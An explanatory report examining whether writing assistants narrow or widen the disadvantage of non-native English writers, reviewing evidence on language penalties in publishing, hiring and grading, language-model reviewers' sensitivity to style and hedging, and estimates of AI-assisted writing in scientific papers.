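# Do writing assistants reduce or reinforce the disadvantage of non-native English writers?

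## Non-native writers, writing assistants and how disadvantage is measured

English is the common language of international science and of much cross-border hiring and higher education. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, note that the hundred top-ranked computer science publications are all published only in English. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, estimate that 95% of the world's population are not native English speakers.

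People who write in English as an additional language tend to spend more time on a text, and readers often judge the text more harshly. Writing assistants (software that corrects, rewrites, translates or drafts text) can remove many of the visible errors. Spelling and grammar checkers did a little of this for decades, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots have been able to do all of it in seconds. The same technology has brought AI detectors (programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text), readers who suspect machine writing, and pressure towards one standard style. An assistant may therefore reduce a writer's disadvantage in some ways and increase it in others. Judging which effect is larger requires deciding who counts as non-native and what counts as a disadvantage.

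### Who counts as a non-native English writer

A non-native English writer is someone who writes in English learned as an additional language, but this definition can be hard to apply. Amano and colleagues, who surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, defined a first language as "the language(s) you learnt to speak at home as a child" and admitted that this is difficult to use in a country such as Nigeria. They put their 40 Nigerian respondents in the same language category as the 112 British ones because they counted English as an official language of both countries.

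Part of the trouble is that "native" can mean several things. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, collected definitions from across linguistics and found that some rest on a person's history with the language, some on proficiency and some on identity. One of their example profiles is Amy, who left Hong Kong for Toronto at two, spoke only Cantonese at first, and now uses English for almost everything except talking to her parents. A definition based on childhood home language would still make her a non-native English writer. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test*, an editorial on recent research, adds that many children start out with more than one language, which undermines the idea of a single "first" one. Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to name the specific trait they mean. For writing, that trait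 is probably how easily someone produces the English a given reader expects, and when and how they learned English is only a rough guide to it.

Most researchers work from papers, applications or essays and cannot ask the writers about their language background, so they infer it from country, institution, name or test scores.

Country labels for native and non-native writers go out of date quickly in places like Singapore. The Singapore Department of Statistics' *General Household Survey 2025* (2026) gives English as the most frequent home language of 58.1% of residents aged five and over, up from 48.3% in 2020. Of the residents who speak mostly English at home, 80.5% also use a vernacular language there. The Star's *Use Singlish at work?* (2026) reports a survey in which the share of respondents who identified most with their mother tongue or their parents' dialects fell from 65.1% in 2013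 to 50.4% in 2024. A Singaporean author can count as native by home language but non-native by declared mother tongue.

Universities differ on who counts as an English speaker for admissions. Georgia Tech waives its English test for citizens of Nigeria and Singapore but not for citizens of India, though an Indian applicant with a degree from an English-medium institution is also exempt. The flowchart in Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Do I need to take the TOEFL?* starts with whether English is the applicant's first language, then exempts people with degrees from seven countries, including Singapore. A graduate of an English-only university in Lagos or Delhi has to request a waiver. A Nigerian citizen who grew up speaking Yoruba is therefore exempt at Georgia Tech but may have to take the test or request a waiver at Stanford.

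Lepp and Smith used Stanford's exemption policy to classify authors at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, as native or non-native English writers, based on the country of the earliest institution each had listed. They call country "a deeply inexact match" for language background. Under this rule, an American who lists only a university in Zurich counts as non-native, and a Chinese researcher who lists only one in California counts as native.

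Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, combined institutions with authors' names to approximate the likelihood that someone is a native speaker. Adding names helps in some cases but misleads in others, such as a Korean American raised in Ohio who has an Asian name or a Hungarian in Boston who does not. Software that sorts names usually guesses race or ethnicity, which is only an indirect indicator of language. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) notes that such tools learn from populations well represented in US and other Western records, and cites a comparison in which they misclassified the race of Black and Filipino scholars most often. Error rates for name-based race and gender tools run from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, according to *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), which also argues that nobody can bound the error in a new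 setting without asking the people concerned. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) compared how the same women were classified under their current and maiden surnames, and traced much of the extra error for Asian and Hispanic women to the married name.

The TOEFL is designed to measure the English of people whose native language is something else, but taking it does not make someone non-native. ETS, which runs the test, reports in its *TOEFL iBT Test and Score Data Summary 2024* that examinees who gave English as their native language averaged 94 out of 120. Examinees from India also averaged 94, and German speakers averaged 101. These figures cannot settle who writes better English, because ETS warns that its examinees do not represent any country's population and that ranking countries by score misuses the data. The sample in *GPT detectors are biased against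 non-native English writers* (2023) has a different weakness, because it uses 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum to represent non-native writing in general.

Misclassifying writers as native or non-native changes the gap a study measures between them. Suppose native writers score 10 points higher than non-native writers of equal merit, and a fifth of the people in each labelled group belong in the other. The labelled groups will then differ by only 6 points, because the true gap shrinks by 40%, the sum of the two error shares (10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 6). This calculation assumes that the misclassified people are typical of their true group, but often they are not. The surname study found that women misclassified because of a married name differed politically from other women of their own racial group. When misclassified people are atypical in this way, the error can push a result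 in either direction.

### Effort, penalty and the cases where English is fairly judged

The disadvantage of non-native writers can mean two different burdens. The first is the extra work a writer does before anyone reads the text, such as spending more evenings on it, paying an editor or asking a colleague for help. The second is the language penalty, the worse outcome a text receives because of its English when its content is equally good. In publishing, *Science over language* describes this penalty as the risk that journals reject a manuscript for its language rather than its scientific merit. Amano and colleagues asked about the two burdens separately, and early-career non-native researchers reported more of both than their native peers.

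The expense of writing in English and the penalty in acceptance rates can change independently. A non-native writer who pays for a week of editing may face no penalty, and her acceptance rate will then match that of a native colleague who paid nothing. An assistant that did the editing for free would not change her acceptance rate, but it would still help her a good deal by saving her that money.

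The penalty is the harder of the two to measure, because measuring it requires comparing texts with equal content. When an author reports that a journal rejected a paper for its English, the science may also have fallen short. A paired design comes closer to isolating the penalty, because researchers show readers two versions of one text that differ only in their English.

Not every markdown for weak English is a penalty in this sense. The TOEFL's writing section measures only English, and a copywriter is paid to write well. US employment law bases the distinction on what the job needs. The U.S. Department of Labor tells employers that they cannot require fluency unless the employee needs it to do the work effectively. A fact sheet from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, ties the requirement to the particular position. An advertising agency can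 require polished English of its copywriters, but that doesn't entitle it to require the same of its night cleaners.

Some academic reviewing has a similar rule. ACL's *Reviewing Advice*, written for referees at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists language or writing style among the often invalid grounds for rejection, except when a referee cannot understand the paper even after a concerted effort. Criteria about clarity are harder to place, because the word can refer to the prose or to the way an author builds an argument. Lepp and Smith examined 56 reviewing rubrics from highly ranked science and engineering publications and classed 83 of the 504 criteria as concerning clarity. A referee can fairly complain about a proof they cannot follow, but usually not about a missing article.

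A rough test is to imagine that an editor corrects the English before the work is judged. If the evaluator would lose information they need, as with the language exam or the copywriter's portfolio, English is part of what they are judging. Otherwise, a lower mark for the uncorrected English is a penalty.

### Four kinds of help

Writing assistants differ in how much of the text they replace. A lab report might contain this clumsy sentence: "We finish the experiment in three week and it give good result."

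Correction changes the least. A grammar checker returns "We finished the experiment in three weeks and it gave good results", which is still recognisably the writer's sentence. Rewriting changes more and might produce "We completed the experiment within three weeks, obtaining strong results." This is smoother, but "strong" is a slightly different claim from "good", and a writer with limited English may not notice the change. In translation, the writer composes in, say, Portuguese and the software supplies every English word, but the argument and its order remain the writer's. In drafting, the writer gives a request or a few notes ("write a results paragraph, three weeks, went well"), and the software supplies the sentences, their order and sometimes content the writer never had in mind.

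The same chatbot can do all four, so a study that records only whether somebody used an assistant cannot distinguish a corrected verb from a ghostwritten page. Kusumegi and colleagues identified probable use by comparing the word patterns of abstracts with those of older abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. The method is tuned to detect rewriting, and they concede that it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the machine's text.

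The suggestions come from a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The software gives the model the writer's draft with an instruction such as "improve this paragraph", adds one of the probable tokens, and repeats until the suggestion is complete. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer. As a result, the model gives common, well-liked wording a higher probability than an unusual but exact phrase. After "We thank the reviewers for their", for example, a model will give most of the probability to words like "helpful" or "insightful" and almost none to "stubborn", even if the reviewers were stubborn.

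Perplexity turns this into a number for a whole text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigned to the $i$-th token, given everything before it, then a text of $N$ tokens has perplexity

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Predictable text has low perplexity. If a language model gave every token in a text a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. If every token had a probability of one in fifty, it would be 50, as if each token were drawn at random from fifty equally likely options. The same essay can score differently on two models. Some AI detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, but a person who relies on a small stock of safe English phrases can write low-perplexity prose without any software.

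### Adding up the gap

The outcome gap is the difference in hiring, acceptance or grades between native and non-native writers of equal merit. Once assistants are in wide use, it helps to split the gap into parts. The following formula is this report's own bookkeeping device and not an established measure:

*Outcome gap with assistants = remaining language penalty + expected cost of false accusation + discount for suspected AI use + unequal quality of help*

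Each term is a difference between the two groups. If readers suspect native and non-native writers equally often and punish them equally hard, suspicion adds nothing to the gap, even if it is unpleasant for everyone. The expected harm from false accusation is the chance of being wrongly accused of submitting machine-written text, multiplied by the harm the accusation does. The last term covers differences in the assistants people can afford and in how well they can judge a suggestion. It could be negative if assistants serve non-native writers better. The sum is a simplification because the terms can overlap. For example, an applicant whom an employer has already rejected over a detector result has no more points to lose. The sum also leaves out bias against foreign names or accents, which better prose does not affect.

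The formula leaves out the writer's own time and money, and the loss of her personal style. This loss of style is part of what researchers call homogenization, in which different writers' texts move towards one style. An applicant can get the job with a letter that no longer sounds like her, and the outcome gap will include her success but not that loss.

Thuy, an invented applicant, is an accountant from Da Nang applying for a job in Manchester. The employer scores applications out of 100, and an equally good native applicant would get 70. Before writing assistants, Thuy's letter and written exercise would have lost 12 points for their English. Now an assistant rewrites her letter and she does the exercise unaided, as the rules require, so the language penalty falls to 2. But the employer has started running the exercises through an AI detector, which wrongly flags 12% of those by writers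 like Thuy and 2% of those by native applicants. A flag takes off 40 points, so the extra ten percentage points of risk lower her score by 4 on average. A recruiter finds her letter suspiciously smooth and takes 3 more points off it than off the native applicant's letter, which had just as much help. Her free assistant also changed "statutory audit" to "legal inspection", an error the native applicant would have caught, and she loses another point for it.

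| Part of the gap (invented points) | Before assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Language penalty | 12 | 2 |
| Expected cost of false accusation | 0 | 4 |
| Discount for suspected AI use | 0 | 3 |
| Unequal quality of help | 0 | 1 |
| **Outcome gap** | **12** | **10** |

The language penalty fell by ten points and the gap by two. If the employer drops the detector, the gap is 6. If it keeps the detector and a flag deducts 60 points instead of 40, the gap is 12 again, as it was before Thuy had any help. None of these figures reflect the fact that the rewritten letter lost her opening story about doing the books for her aunt's noodle stall.

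## What non-native writing costs in publishing, hiring and grading

Thuy's 12-point penalty was hypothetical. Researchers have tried to measure the real penalty at journals and among employers. Much of their data predates ChatGPT, which is useful here because a referee who disliked an abstract's English in 2019 was not reacting to suspected machine writing.

### Publishing

Amano and colleagues surveyed environmental scientists of eight nationalities between June and October 2021. They grouped the nationalities by each country's score on an English proficiency index, with Bolivian, Spanish and Ukrainian researchers in a "moderate" group and Bangladeshi, Japanese and Nepali researchers in a "low" one. Among people who had published a single paper in English, the moderate group needed a median 46.6% more time than native speakers to read a paper, and the low group 90.8% more. Amano and colleagues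 calculate that a doctoral student could spend up to 19.1 extra working days a year on reading alone.

The moderate-proficiency group took 50.6% longer than native speakers to draft a paper, and the low-proficiency group took 29.8% longer. The uncertainty range for the low-proficiency group runs from 6.6% to 59.3%, so its surprisingly smaller delay may not be meaningful. Non-native respondents also estimated how long the same paper would have taken them in their first language. Their estimates were lower than the times native speakers reported, so the delay seems to come from writing in English. This comparison is a little shaky because it sets reported times against estimates of a hypothetical task.

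The gap in drafting time between native and non-native English speakers disappears among researchers with longer publication lists. Some non-native speakers will have got faster, but Amano and colleagues suspect that others, who did not, had left research before the survey.

Money affects who gets help with their English. Most native speakers ask somebody to proofread fewer than half of their papers, while nearly all the non-native groups ask for help with 75% or more of theirs. Japanese researchers tend to pay an editing service, and those in the group with moderate English proficiency tend to ask someone to proofread as a favour. Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers mostly do neither.

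The rejection figures come closest to measuring a language penalty. Among researchers with one English paper, 38.1% of the moderate group and 35.9% of the low group said a journal had rejected their work because of its English, compared with 14.4% of native speakers. The gap in revision requests is much wider. About 42.5% of each non-native group said journals asked them to improve their English often, most of the time or always, compared with 3.4% of native speakers.

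All of this depends on authors' memories and their interpretation of editors' motives. A rejection letter often gives several reasons, and a Spanish ecologist who expects trouble over her English may remember that one, while a British colleague with the same letter blames the statistics. The revision figures are probably more reliable, since a referee or editor had to write the request down. However, a request for better English takes up the author's time without necessarily preventing publication. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, a survey of Colombian biologists, has a similar figure (43.5% reported rejections or revisions over grammar or style) but no comparison group of native speakers, so it does not conclude that Colombians fare worse.

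Acceptance rates can be measured without relying on anyone's memory. Lab Manager's *Study Reveals Inequity in Journal Peer Review* describes a synthesis of 31 earlier studies in which acceptance rates were lower for authors at Asian institutions, in countries where English is not the primary language, and in less developed countries. Many authors fit all three descriptions, so the synthesis cannot separate the effect of English from that of a small laboratory budget. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* that adjusted for possible confounders and still found lower acceptance for non-English-speaking countries, though no adjustment can fully account for the quality of the science.

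Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, took four real conference abstracts on language and communication disorders and prepared a standard and a non-standard English version of each, keeping the science the same. For the non-standard version, one native Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese and another translated it back. They then corrected any changes to the science and made sure the English was noticeably off but still easy to follow. For example, "development of tone in bilingual children" became "development of the tone in bilingual child". Researchers from the field rated each abstract's scientific quality on a five-point scale without being told who had written it.

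The abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings (b = −1.34, p = .048). The coefficient comes from a model for ordered ratings, and if that model had the usual logistic form, it describes a change in the log odds of reaching any given rating or better:

$$e^{-1.34} \approx 0.26$$

The odds of being rated "high quality" or better fall to about a quarter, so an abstract with an even chance in standard English would have about a 21% chance in the other version. That effect is large but very imprecisely estimated. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval for the coefficient from about −2.67 to −0.01, which corresponds to a chance of anywhere from 6% to just under 50%.

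The experiment also had several problems, all of which Politzer-Ahles and colleagues report. Of 102 people who opened the survey, 37 rated all four abstracts and 16 rated some. Because of a set-up error, half the participants saw every abstract in standard English, and only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions. The researchers reanalysed the data to work around these problems. Among participants who rated all four abstracts, the coefficient shrank to −0.94 (p = .184). For the two abstracts that appeared in both versions, it was −0.72 (p = .209), and one of them showed no clear difference between versions. In their preferred analysis, the researchers tested whether these two abstracts were simply weaker than the others. The two abstracts were not rated lower when all four were in standard English, only when they themselves were in non-standard English (interaction p = .033).

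Every version of the analysis points the same way, but none is strong, and the researchers call the results "statistically inconclusive". They did not rerun the survey because they thought a repeat would be more useful with real conference reviews. Macharla Vasu and colleagues still cite the experiment in 2026 as preliminary evidence. The English used in the experiment was deliberately worse than that of most non-native scholars the researchers had worked with or read, so a typical author would probably lose less.

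If referees do mark down non-native authors' papers, the wording is a more likely cause than the author's affiliation. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract, and randomly varied whether its author worked at a prestigious US university, a less prestigious US one, or a less prestigious one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, any difference between the groups was probably smaller than 0.3 points. The raters had nothing at stake and had to read the abstract, whereas an editor with forty submissions might skip one from an unfamiliar university, but this is still a fairly precise null result.

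### Hiring

Employers' reactions to language errors are better documented, although most experiments use the kind of spelling mistakes native speakers make. In *Do Employers Forgive Applicants' Bad Spelling in Résumés?*, Lacroux and Martin Lacroux (2016) had 536 professional recruiters evaluate application forms. Spelling errors hurt an applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist as much as a lack of work experience did. The recruiters' own spelling affected their judgment.

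In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of as few as two spelling errors in a job application, where earlier experimenters had used at least five. In April 2020 they gave 445 recruiters in Flanders three résumés each from fictitious graduates, with zero, two or five Dutch spelling errors, for one of eight jobs ranging from production worker to air traffic controller. Recruiters rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would invite the applicant to an interview. Two errors lowered the rating by the equivalent of 7.3 percentage points and five by 18.5. Volunteering experience raised it by about 7 points, so two errors such as "vollybal" for "volleybal" roughly cancelled out its benefit.

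These are stated intentions, and the sample probably makes the effect look larger than it is. It included only recruiters who answered yes when asked whether the applicants had differed in language care, which excluded any who missed the mistakes and so penalised nobody for them. The applicants were also Belgian nationals with Flemish names writing in their mother tongue.

The best-designed experiment on second-language writing used Swedish. In *Employers' Language Proficiency Requirements and Hiring of Immigrants*, Carlsson, Eriksson and Rooth (2026) sent 3,154 fictitious applications to Swedish employers between February 2020 and April 2021, covering 17 occupations at every skill level. The fictitious applicants were immigrants from Germany, Poland, Romania and the UK. A linguist who specialised in Swedish as a second language wrote the cover letter at four levels, ranging from what someone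 might write after Sweden's basic course for immigrants to what could pass for a native speaker's writing. She included typical learners' mistakes and simplifications, but no simple misspellings and nothing that common word processors would underline.

Employers invited about 8% of applicants at the lowest level to an interview and about 15% at the highest, with each step up adding around two percentage points. Going from the lowest level to the highest helped about as much as six extra years of work experience, based on the researchers' comparison with earlier Swedish data. The effect did not detectably differ between high-skilled jobs and entry-level jobs that immigrants often take.

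This is the strongest evidence of a disadvantage in any of the settings. The employers were real and didn't know about the experiment, the letters were randomly assigned, and the outcome was an actual invitation. How far the result applies to English is a matter of judgment, though its direction probably generalizes better than its size. Few immigrants know any Swedish before they arrive, so a Swedish employer may take weak writing as a sign of recent arrival, while a British employer might not interpret weak English that way.

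Assumptions about their English put some job applicants at a disadvantage even when they make no mistakes in it. For *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, Oreopoulos (2009) sent fictitious résumés with no language errors to employers in Toronto. Among applicants whose education and experience were all Canadian, 16% of those with English-sounding names got an interview request, against 11% of those with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names. In the larger published version, Oreopoulos (2011) also randomised whether applicants listed fluency in several languages, but this did not narrow the gap. Yet when he discussed the results with recruiters, they justified passing over such applicants by citing concerns about language.

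J-PAL, a research network that summarises randomised trials for policymakers, concludes that employers may give too much weight to concerns about language and too little to what the résumé lists. It notes that a phone call is a cheap way to find out how well an applicant speaks. Better writing would not close this part of the gap, because the letters were already flawless.

In a US experiment, *The influence of resume quality and ethnicity cues on employment decisions*, Shore, Tashchian and Forrester varied both errors and ethnicity in résumés for a sales manager's job. Résumés full of errors led to fewer interviews and hires and to lower salary offers. Ethnicity did not change the likelihood of an interview or a job, but it did change the pay. Black applicants with error-free résumés were offered over 6% less than White applicants whose résumés were full of errors.

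### Weaker English or weaker work?

One objection to calling any of this a penalty is that readers are responding sensibly. People who write poor English may also do poorer work on average, perhaps because they had worse schooling or less time, and bad English can make good work hard to follow.

Language quality may be linked to merit, and the survey and the acceptance records cannot separate the two. The paired designs can answer at least part of this objection, because the experimenters supplied the content. The Swedish applicant with the 8% callback rate had the same history as the one with 15%. Even if language and merit are linked in the wider population, that would not explain a difference between two letters that describe the same person.

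Lack of clarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues did not check whether readers understood the non-standard abstracts, and although they collected clarity ratings, their paper analyses only the quality scores. The Swedish letters contained simplifications as well as mistakes, and a simplified letter may give an employer slightly less information. The Flemish résumés are the cleanest test, because a misspelling like "vollybal" is easy to understand but still counted against the applicant.

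Sterkens and colleagues had the Flemish recruiters rate each applicant's abilities and character, then estimated how much of the error penalty those ratings explained. Perceived mental ability accounted for 32.2% of it, conscientiousness for 12.1% and interpersonal skills for 9.0%. Recruiters gave these ratings just after their hiring decision, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. But if the estimates are roughly right, about half of the penalty comes from recruiters' guesses about the applicant.

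A guess like that is at least arguable for a native speaker, who could have run a spellcheck, but it is much weaker for someone writing in a third language, whose missing article is little evidence of their diligence or intelligence. No experiment described here tests whether readers judge the same mistake differently depending on whether they believe the writer is a native speaker, so it is unknown whether recruiters are more lenient with non-native writers.

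The Swedish result is open to a different objection, that employers may simply need people who know Swedish. Carlsson and colleagues surveyed recruiters about the same applicants, and 38% of the recruiters explained their ratings. More than three quarters of the explanations cited the job's need for the language, and under 6% mentioned hidden qualities such as willingness to learn. Job advertisements are consistent with this, since the share asking for Swedish across the 17 occupations rose from about 10% in 2007 to about 35% in 2019, with little difference between skill levels. An employer who needs a care worker to write patient notes has a fair reason to judge applicants' Swedish, so the part of the seven-point gap that comes from such needs is not a language penalty.

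Poor writing clearly reduces applicants' chances of an interview, but it is unclear how much of this penalty is unjustified. Only a minority of recruiters gave explanations, and job requirements are the respectable reason to give. Oreopoulos heard much the same reason about résumés that contained no errors and sometimes listed fluency. The language requirement is a weaker justification for rejecting a scientific paper, because a journal can have the English corrected after acceptance.

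### Grading

Marking a student's essay raises both problems at once. Many rubrics award points for language openly, and a teacher who follows one is applying a rule. A penalty would have to show up elsewhere. Suppose a history rubric gives 20 points for language and 80 for argument and evidence. A student who loses 8 of the 20 for her grammar has lost them legitimately. If the same grammar also makes the marker take 5 points off an argument that would have got full credit in cleaner prose, those 5 points are the language penalty. (The numbers are invented.)

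Measuring the disadvantage of non-native writers takes two experiments. One compares teachers' content scores for paired texts with and without language errors. The other keeps the text the same and changes the supposed author. The distinction matters in practice because a writing assistant can remove errors but can do little about how readers react to the author's name.

*Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* cites work by Lindsey and Crusan, who found that readers' evaluations of a text seemed to depend on the non-native writer's ethnicity and not on the grammar. If that holds for teachers generally, correcting students' English would do little for their marks. But a second-hand summary is weak evidence, and it seems to conflict with Nielsen and colleagues' finding that scientists hardly cared where an author worked. The two findings could both be true, since a foreign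 university on an abstract is quite a different cue from a foreign student in a class.

The case for a language penalty is weakest in grading. Recruiters infer ability from spelling, so teachers might too. But a teacher usually reads the whole essay with a rubric and may know the student, while a recruiter skims. The size of any penalty therefore probably differs between the two settings, though these differences aren't enough to estimate it.

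### Software as the reader

Some referees now use language models to help write reviews, and employers use automated systems to screen applicants. A model may or may not repeat human reactions to non-native English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this for peer review with a paired design much larger than any used with human referees. They took 504 papers from the 2026 reviewing cycle of ICLR, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, rewrite each in two grammatical styles. One had the wide vocabulary and varied phrasing that linguists associate with native academic writing, and the other had the narrower range associated with non-native writing. For example, the first describes a task as "no straightforward matter", while the second says "to study such effects in a systematic way is difficult".

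Six models then reviewed every version and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Separately, the researchers compared a confident rewrite of each paper with a cautious one full of phrases such as "appears" and "tend to". The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version scored higher, and the rest were ties.

| Reviewing model | Native style higher | Non-native style higher | Confident higher | Cautious higher |
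|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

None of the differences between native and non-native style is statistically significant, and the average scores of the two versions differ by at most a tenth of a point. To check whether the rewrites were simply too alike to tell apart, the researchers instructed three of the models to put substantial weight on style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times. Without that instruction, the models criticised the presentation of native-style papers slightly less and praised it slightly more, but this did not affect the scores.

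This result is encouraging for writers deciding how much help to accept. It suggests that a plainer non-native style does little harm with these reviewers once the errors are gone, so correction would be enough and wholesale rewriting would gain little. The experiment doesn't show what happens when errors remain, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues deliberately excluded them. It is therefore not a repeat of the experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues with machines in place of people.

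The models did react strongly to confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one, though the science was the same in both. The experiment gives no evidence that non-native writers hedge more and are therefore disadvantaged by this. The native-style rewrites contained more hedges than the non-native ones (2.3 per thousand words against 1.5), and both had far fewer than the cautious version (13.6). Linguists have found that native and non-native writers differ in the range and precision of their hedging, which doesn't mean that either group hedges more.

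Models that score job interviews also rate hedged answers lower. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) gave seven models pairs of interview answers with equivalent content, one of them padded with phrases like "I think" and "it seems". The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and the confident ones 3.28. The hedged answers therefore scored about 20% lower, not the 25.6% the researchers report, which is roughly the gap divided by the lower score. They were mainly concerned with women, who hedge slightly more in interviews, and did not test non-native English.

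Speakers of African-American English are usually native speakers, so dialect is a separate matter. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate the traits conveyed by 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair expressed the same intent in African-American and in standard American English. The models rated the African-American versions worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap widened when they rated both versions together.

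None of this shows how a model treats second-language mistakes, but the side-by-side effect is a reason for caution about the peer-review result. The reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study saw one version of a paper at a time, whereas a system that ranks two hundred applicants for one job has to compare them. A difference in style that doesn't affect a model's review of a single paper could still determine which of two similar applicants ranks higher.

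## What assistance changes in scientific publishing

Chatbots can quickly correct errors like the missing articles and stray plurals that lowered ratings in Politzer-Ahles and colleagues' experiment. Non-native scientists therefore have more reason than most to use them, and there is good evidence that they do. The evidence that chatbots help them get more of their work into journals is much weaker.

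### Who uses assistants, and how researchers can tell

Authors almost never disclose that they used AI. He and Bu (2025) found in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* that about 0.1% of the papers in their full-text sample from 2023 onwards acknowledged using it. Researchers who want to know which authors had help must infer it from the wording of their papers.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, did this for 2.06 million biomedical articles that journals accepted between 2021 and 2024. They started with two figures for every word: the share of human sentences that contain it and the share of machine-written ones. A word might turn up in one human sentence in 10,000 and in one machine sentence in 500 (invented figures), so it is 20 times as common in machine text. Multiplying the shares for all the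 words that a sentence does and does not contain gives $P(x)$, the probability of sentence $x$ if a person wrote it, and $Q(x)$, its probability if a model did. If a fraction $\alpha$ of a paper's sentences come from a model, the probability of each sentence is

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(x) + \alpha\,Q(x)$$

and the estimate for the paper is the value of $\alpha$ that makes its sentences, taken together, most probable.

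This method mostly fails to detect correction, so an author who asks a chatbot only to fix the grammar will usually count as unassisted. In earlier tests, light proofreading by a language model raised the estimate by about one percentage point, while restructuring raised it to about 50% and full generation to as much as 97%.

After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of machine-written sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The estimates were above zero before the release because the method misclassifies some human sentences as machine-written. The rise was larger in countries where adults score worse on an English proficiency index. It was 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands and 10.2 in China.

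The rise was also steeper among less established scientists. In non-English-speaking countries, the share rose by 9.5 points in papers whose last author had been publishing for under 15 years, and by 7.3 points where the last author was more senior. Papers from the world's top 100 institutions changed less than papers from elsewhere. But among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, seniority made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is because first authors usually write the draft, so they face the language problem however senior they are.

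After adjusting for journal and field, Liu and colleagues found a difference of only about two percentage points between English-speaking and other countries. This is probably an underestimate, because they count a country as English-speaking if at least 20% of its people speak English, which puts India, Nigeria, Egypt and South Korea in the same group as the United States. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used a list of seven countries where they judged native speakers to predominate. In 2025, 37% of biomedical papers from those countries showed signs of LLM assistance, compared with 72% of papers from everywhere else. Among large countries, South Korea had the highest rate, at 85%, and the UK the lowest, at 28%.

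These percentages are much higher than Liu and colleagues' partly because they count papers with any trace of help and not the share of sentences in each paper. They also come from a different calculation. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 pointed to 33%. Let $q$ be the observed share, $h$ the share expected from human writers alone, and $m$ the share among assisted abstracts. The proportion of assisted abstracts is then

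$$\beta = \frac{q-h}{m-h} \;\ge\; \frac{q-h}{1-h} = \frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.25$$

because $m$ is unknown but cannot exceed 1. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated this with sets of marker words large enough that almost every assisted text should contain at least one. That brings $m$ close to 1 and the lower bound close to the true proportion. For full papers the result was 89% by December 2025. Earlier researchers had stopped at the raw gap, $q-h$, which is one reason they put the figure for 2024 at 12% to 16% while Holzwarth and colleagues put it at 52%.

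The calculation assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend. People may have picked up words common in chatbot output or begun to avoid them, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger. Still, the estimate is roughly consistent with a publisher's survey in mid-2025, which found that over 70% of researchers used language models for writing. With use this common, comparing assisted with unassisted authors gets harder every year, because few unassisted authors remain in a country like China and those who do are probably unusual.

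### Do assisted authors produce more?

Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, tried to measure how much more scientists produce once they have a writing assistant. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which includes mathematics, physics and computer science, 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology), and 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences and law). They left out core AI research because it was growing rapidly for other reasons.

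Their detector also compares word patterns, but only in abstracts. The researchers counted an author as an "adopter" from the month when one of the author's abstracts first crossed the detector's threshold onward. They compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change among similar authors whose abstracts never crossed it. If adopters go from two preprints a year to three while the others stay at two, the gain is 50%.

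| Repository | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

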